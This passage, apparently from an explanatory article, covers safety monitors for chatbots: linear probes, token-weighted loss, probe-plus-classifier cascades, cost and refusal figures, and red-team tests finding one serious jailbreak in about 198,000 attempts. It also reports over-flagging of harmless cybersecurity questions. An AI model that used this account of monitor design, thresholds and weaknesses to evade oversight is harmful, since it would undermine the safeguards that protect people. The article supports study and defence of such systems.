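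The second was a weighted loss. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary cross-entropy would penalise the probe for giving those opening tokens a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to *e*ᶻ, where *z* is its smoothed score. If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, they get about 1%, 5% and 95% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises even one confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single flag can block the rest of the response.

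On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past the safeguards, the probe did better than the smaller language-model classifier and almost as well as a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

#### Combining the stages

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs the Haiku classifier and computes a final score of 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score. For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. Including the probe's score helps because its errors were less correlated with those of the language-model classifiers than the classifiers' errors were with each other.

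| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

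The probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that the system would add only roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell 87% from the 0.38% published for the original system, but the two intermediate systems in the table refused slightly less than the final one.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No method worked on all eight. But if the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system before it, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had a 48% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. The results support the claim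 that a probe can cut costs without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't establish that it makes the system safer.

### Checks before relying on a score

A developer should run these checks on the whole system, and on the first stage by itself:

- Have people label responses from the intended use, including some that the first stage passed. In the example with a million responses, only about 8 in every 1,000 passed responses are harmful, so a sample of a few hundred would say little about what the system misses.
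- Train a simple classifier on word counts and response length, and check that the head clearly beats it.
- Measure false alarms on harmless texts that sound harmful. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A judge won't necessarily fix this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of those questions.
- Set the threshold on local data, because thresholds often fail on new sources.
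- Report safety and helpfulness separately. Xu and colleagues' average accuracy rose by more than 4 points with the judge's help, while safety rose by 0.6.
- Repeat the checks whenever the backbone changes, even if the old head still ranks responses well.

Setting the threshold reliably can take hundreds of labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends running both models on a labelled sample and choosing the cheapest threshold that loses no more than 2 points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 responses, only the cascade is right on five and only the judge is right on another five. The measured loss is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is about 5 points. Lowering that bound to 2 points would take almost 700 labels at the same rate of disagreement.

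### The case for using only the judge

Sun and colleagues concede that cheaper computing may make their approach obsolete, and it may already have done so for many small services. Jeon and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10 for each response, a million responses cost about $156. The SorryBench judge uses GPT-4o-mini and did better than both encoders. Using the larger encoder by itself would save about $100 per million responses, which wouldn't pay for the time needed to train it, set its threshold and keep checking it. Longer conversations and more expensive judges would raise the cost, but a service with 10,000 responses a day could afford a much higher price.

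For large operators, Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every exchange with a model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of running the chatbot. This would still be true if both models became ten times cheaper. Speed also matters when a system has to stop a harmful response while the chatbot is writing it.

Training and research also need many scores. Sun and colleagues estimate that one best-of-500 evaluation, covering three chatbots and two datasets, takes 6 million passes through a reward model and over 100 hours on a V100 GPU. In Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the chatbot's responses formed about 117,000 pairs. Their judge could handle 200 requests a minute in the benchmark tests, so judging every pair at that rate would have taken almost 10 hours. Sending the judge only the most uncertain 18% of pairs raised the trained chatbot's win rate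 on one benchmark from 28.1% to 29.8%.

The small model might still be useful even if the LLM judge were free. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining two language-model classifiers.
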